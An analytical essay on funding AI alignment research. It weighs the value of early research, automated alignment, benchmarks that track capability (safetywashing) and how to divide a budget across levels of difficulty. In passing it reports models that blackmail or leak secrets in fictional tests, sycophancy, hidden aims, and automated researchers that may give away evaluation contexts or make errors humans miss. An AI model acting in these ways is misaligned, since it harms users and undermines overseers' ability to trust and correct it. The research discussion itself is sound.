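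Uncertainty about whether a risk is real is, if anything, a reason to fund research on it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is dangerous by default. A long pause in development would cost $1 trillion and remove the danger, while carrying on would cost $20 trillion if the danger is real. Carrying on has an expected cost of $2 trillion, so a government that had to decide without knowing more should pause. If research could first establish whether the danger is real, the government would pause only if it was, at an expected cost of $100 billion. The research would therefore save an expected $900 billion, and a programme with a 10% chance of finding the answer would be worth $90 billion.

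The numbers are invented, but the result does not depend much on them. Research is valuable when nobody knows the answer and a costly decision depends on it.

### Turbojets in 1920

*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reports that LeCun compared worrying about superhuman AI alignment today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939. An engineer studying jet safety in 1920 would have had to guess at the fuel, temperatures and metals, but 20 years later could have tested an engine. By this argument, early funding for alignment mostly goes to answering the wrong questions.

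But some research from 1920 did make jets safer. In that year the British engineer A. A. Griffith wrote a paper on why cracks spread through glass. About three decades later, other engineers had turned his idea into a method for metals, which now helps engineers predict cracks in parts such as fan blades. Basic theory can be useful before anyone has settled on a design, and it may take so long to mature that the work has to start early.

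The comparison also depends on how similar today's AI is to the kind that could be dangerous. LeCun expects dangerous AI to have a different basic design, which would put researchers today in the position of jet engineers in 1920, who had no working engine to study. Boaz Barak expects it to be a larger version of today's models, which would make the present more like 1940, when engineers had working jet engines to study and some were already catching fire.

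The AI Futures Project argues for starting work early even if the danger is 25 or 50 years off. Doctors, for example, would have more working antibiotics today if their predecessors had prescribed them more sparingly. The group accepts that distant problems are harder to foresee and that early efforts should count for less because they may fail, but it thinks they should still count for something.

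### What AI research assistants change

AI that can do research makes waiting to spend more attractive. Suppose a dollar spent in three years will buy four times as much alignment research as a dollar spent now, because AI will do most of the work, but there is a 50% chance that the results will come too late. Waiting would still buy twice as much useful research on average. If the chance of being too late were 80%, waiting would buy only 0.8 times as much, so spending the dollar now would be better.

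This calculation assumes that later research doesn't depend on earlier research, which is doubtful. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak had already argued against waiting for an AI scientist to solve alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how that plan could fail even if the AIs doing the research don't try to sabotage it.

In one plan, each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is safe. Some of this work is easy to check, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid. Other tasks are "fuzzy", such as deciding what an honesty test on a small model implies about a large one, and people often judge the results badly. An AI trained to win human approval will make fewer of the mistakes people notice, so the mistakes left in its research will be ones people miss.

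An AI that does alignment research may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. It might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model being studied that it is in a test. Since copies of one AI share their training, a hundred studies could all rest on the same error. Later experiments corrected physicists' belief in an ether that carried light, but alignment researchers who wrongly judged a superintelligence to be safe might not get the chance to correct their mistake.

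There is some evidence on the easier kind of work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested automated researchers on ten known failures, with 28 experienced people as a comparison, and found that the automated researchers could reduce such failures. But the experiment used only failures that benchmarks or automatic audits can measure, and it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

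Irving and Jacob Pfau helped write the warning about automated alignment and then co-founded Resolution, which depends on automated alignment. They argue that theory gives people a better way to filter out false progress. AI models can suggest conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs, and by June 2026 they had disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Somebody still has to choose which theorems are worth proving, and Resolution says models are well behind the best people at this. It is not confident that automation will work in time.

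This suggests that funders should pay early for work that AI will not speed up much, such as training researchers, building organisations and working out how to check research done by AI. They can leave more of the computing and routine experiments until later, when the same money will buy more.

The right kind of training depends on when advanced AI arrives. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 might finish in 2032, which is too late on the AI Futures Project's forecast but well before Ege Erdil's median of 2040. Coefficient Giving covers both cases, with one team planning for transformative AI within a few years and others spreading their grants across different dates. Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers rather than beginners, so some other organisation will have to train new researchers. Resolution worries that its hiring may leave fewer people to do this.

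### Would companies do it anyway?

Some safety problems disappear as models become more capable, and companies will pay for capability without encouragement. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to identify these problems in *Safetywashing*. They combined the results of a dozen ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, then measured how that score correlated with results on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that the capability score and the safety benchmark rank the models in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that the orders are opposite.

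| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Resisting "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards | −0.31 |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |

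About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined mostly tracked capability. A company could train a larger model, score better on these benchmarks and advertise the result as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". They note that researchers applying for grants face a similar temptation. They recommend moving effort to problems that will remain, or get worse, as models grow.

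The pattern in the table makes sense because a more capable model knows more about ethics, but that knowledge does not make it behave better. Later tests of behaviour mostly support this. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to particular people's lives, compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Opus scored 0.71 points higher on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

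Correlations like these can shrink as more models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) first found a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18. They also found that more capable models were somewhat more likely to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, but that correlation shrank from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40. The safest reading is that capability does not reliably improve behaviour, rather than that it makes behaviour worse.

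Wang and colleagues give another reason to be careful when paying for results. One of the benchmarks asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

A funder should ask whether larger models will fix a problem by themselves and whether a company would lose money by ignoring it. Factual mistakes need little charitable funding, because larger models tend to make fewer of them and companies lose money if they ignore them. Cheating may persist in larger models, but companies lose customers over it, so they have a reason to fix it. Larger models won't by themselves remove hidden aims or show that a profitable method cannot be made safe, and companies would not lose money by neglecting either problem, so both need charitable funding.

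### Dividing a budget by difficulty

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard AI safety might be. It runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP in between. Engineers made steam engines safe largely by fixing what went wrong. Apollo needed an enormous, organised effort, but its engineers knew roughly what they had to achieve. P versus NP is a question about the limits of computation that mathematicians have been unable to answer since the early 1970s, and more money would not obviously have helped.

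Nobody knows where alignment belongs on this scale, so a funder has to divide the money among the possibilities. The value of research on each version depends on how likely that version is, how great the danger would be without extra research, and how much of the danger research could remove. Multiplying the three gives the expected reduction in risk. If each doubling of the money spent on a version brings the same further reduction, the best split is in proportion to these products. Here is an example with invented numbers:

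| Version of the problem | Chance it is the true one | Risk without extra research | Fraction removed by each doubling | Expected reduction, in percentage points | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (steam engine) | 40% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.004 | 7% |
| Hard (Apollo) | 40% | 10% | 1% | 0.04 | 74% |
| Very hard (P versus NP) | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 19% |

Out of $1 billion, the easy version would get about $70 million for independent evaluations and accident investigations, because the risk is small and companies will do most of the work. The hard version would get $740 million for work such as studying models' internals, building monitors that fail in different ways and checking research done by AI. The very hard version would get $190 million for theory and for finding out whether current methods can work at all. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is close to that amount,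 though Resolution may spend it over several years. Resilience would need a separate and probably much larger budget, since most of it is not research.

An optimist who saw a 90% chance that alignment is easy, a 9% chance that it is hard and a 1% chance that it is very hard would still split most of the money almost evenly between the easy and hard versions, with about 3% going to the very hard one. Being fairly sure that alignment is ordinary engineering is therefore a weak reason to fund only that kind of work.

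The split is much more sensitive to whether theory can succeed. If each doubling removed 1% of the risk in the very hard version instead of 0.1%, that version's share would rise from 19% to 69%. Resolution's first few years should provide some evidence on this, which is a reason to fund theory early. A finding that a popular alignment method cannot work would also be most useful before a company uses that method to train a superintelligence.
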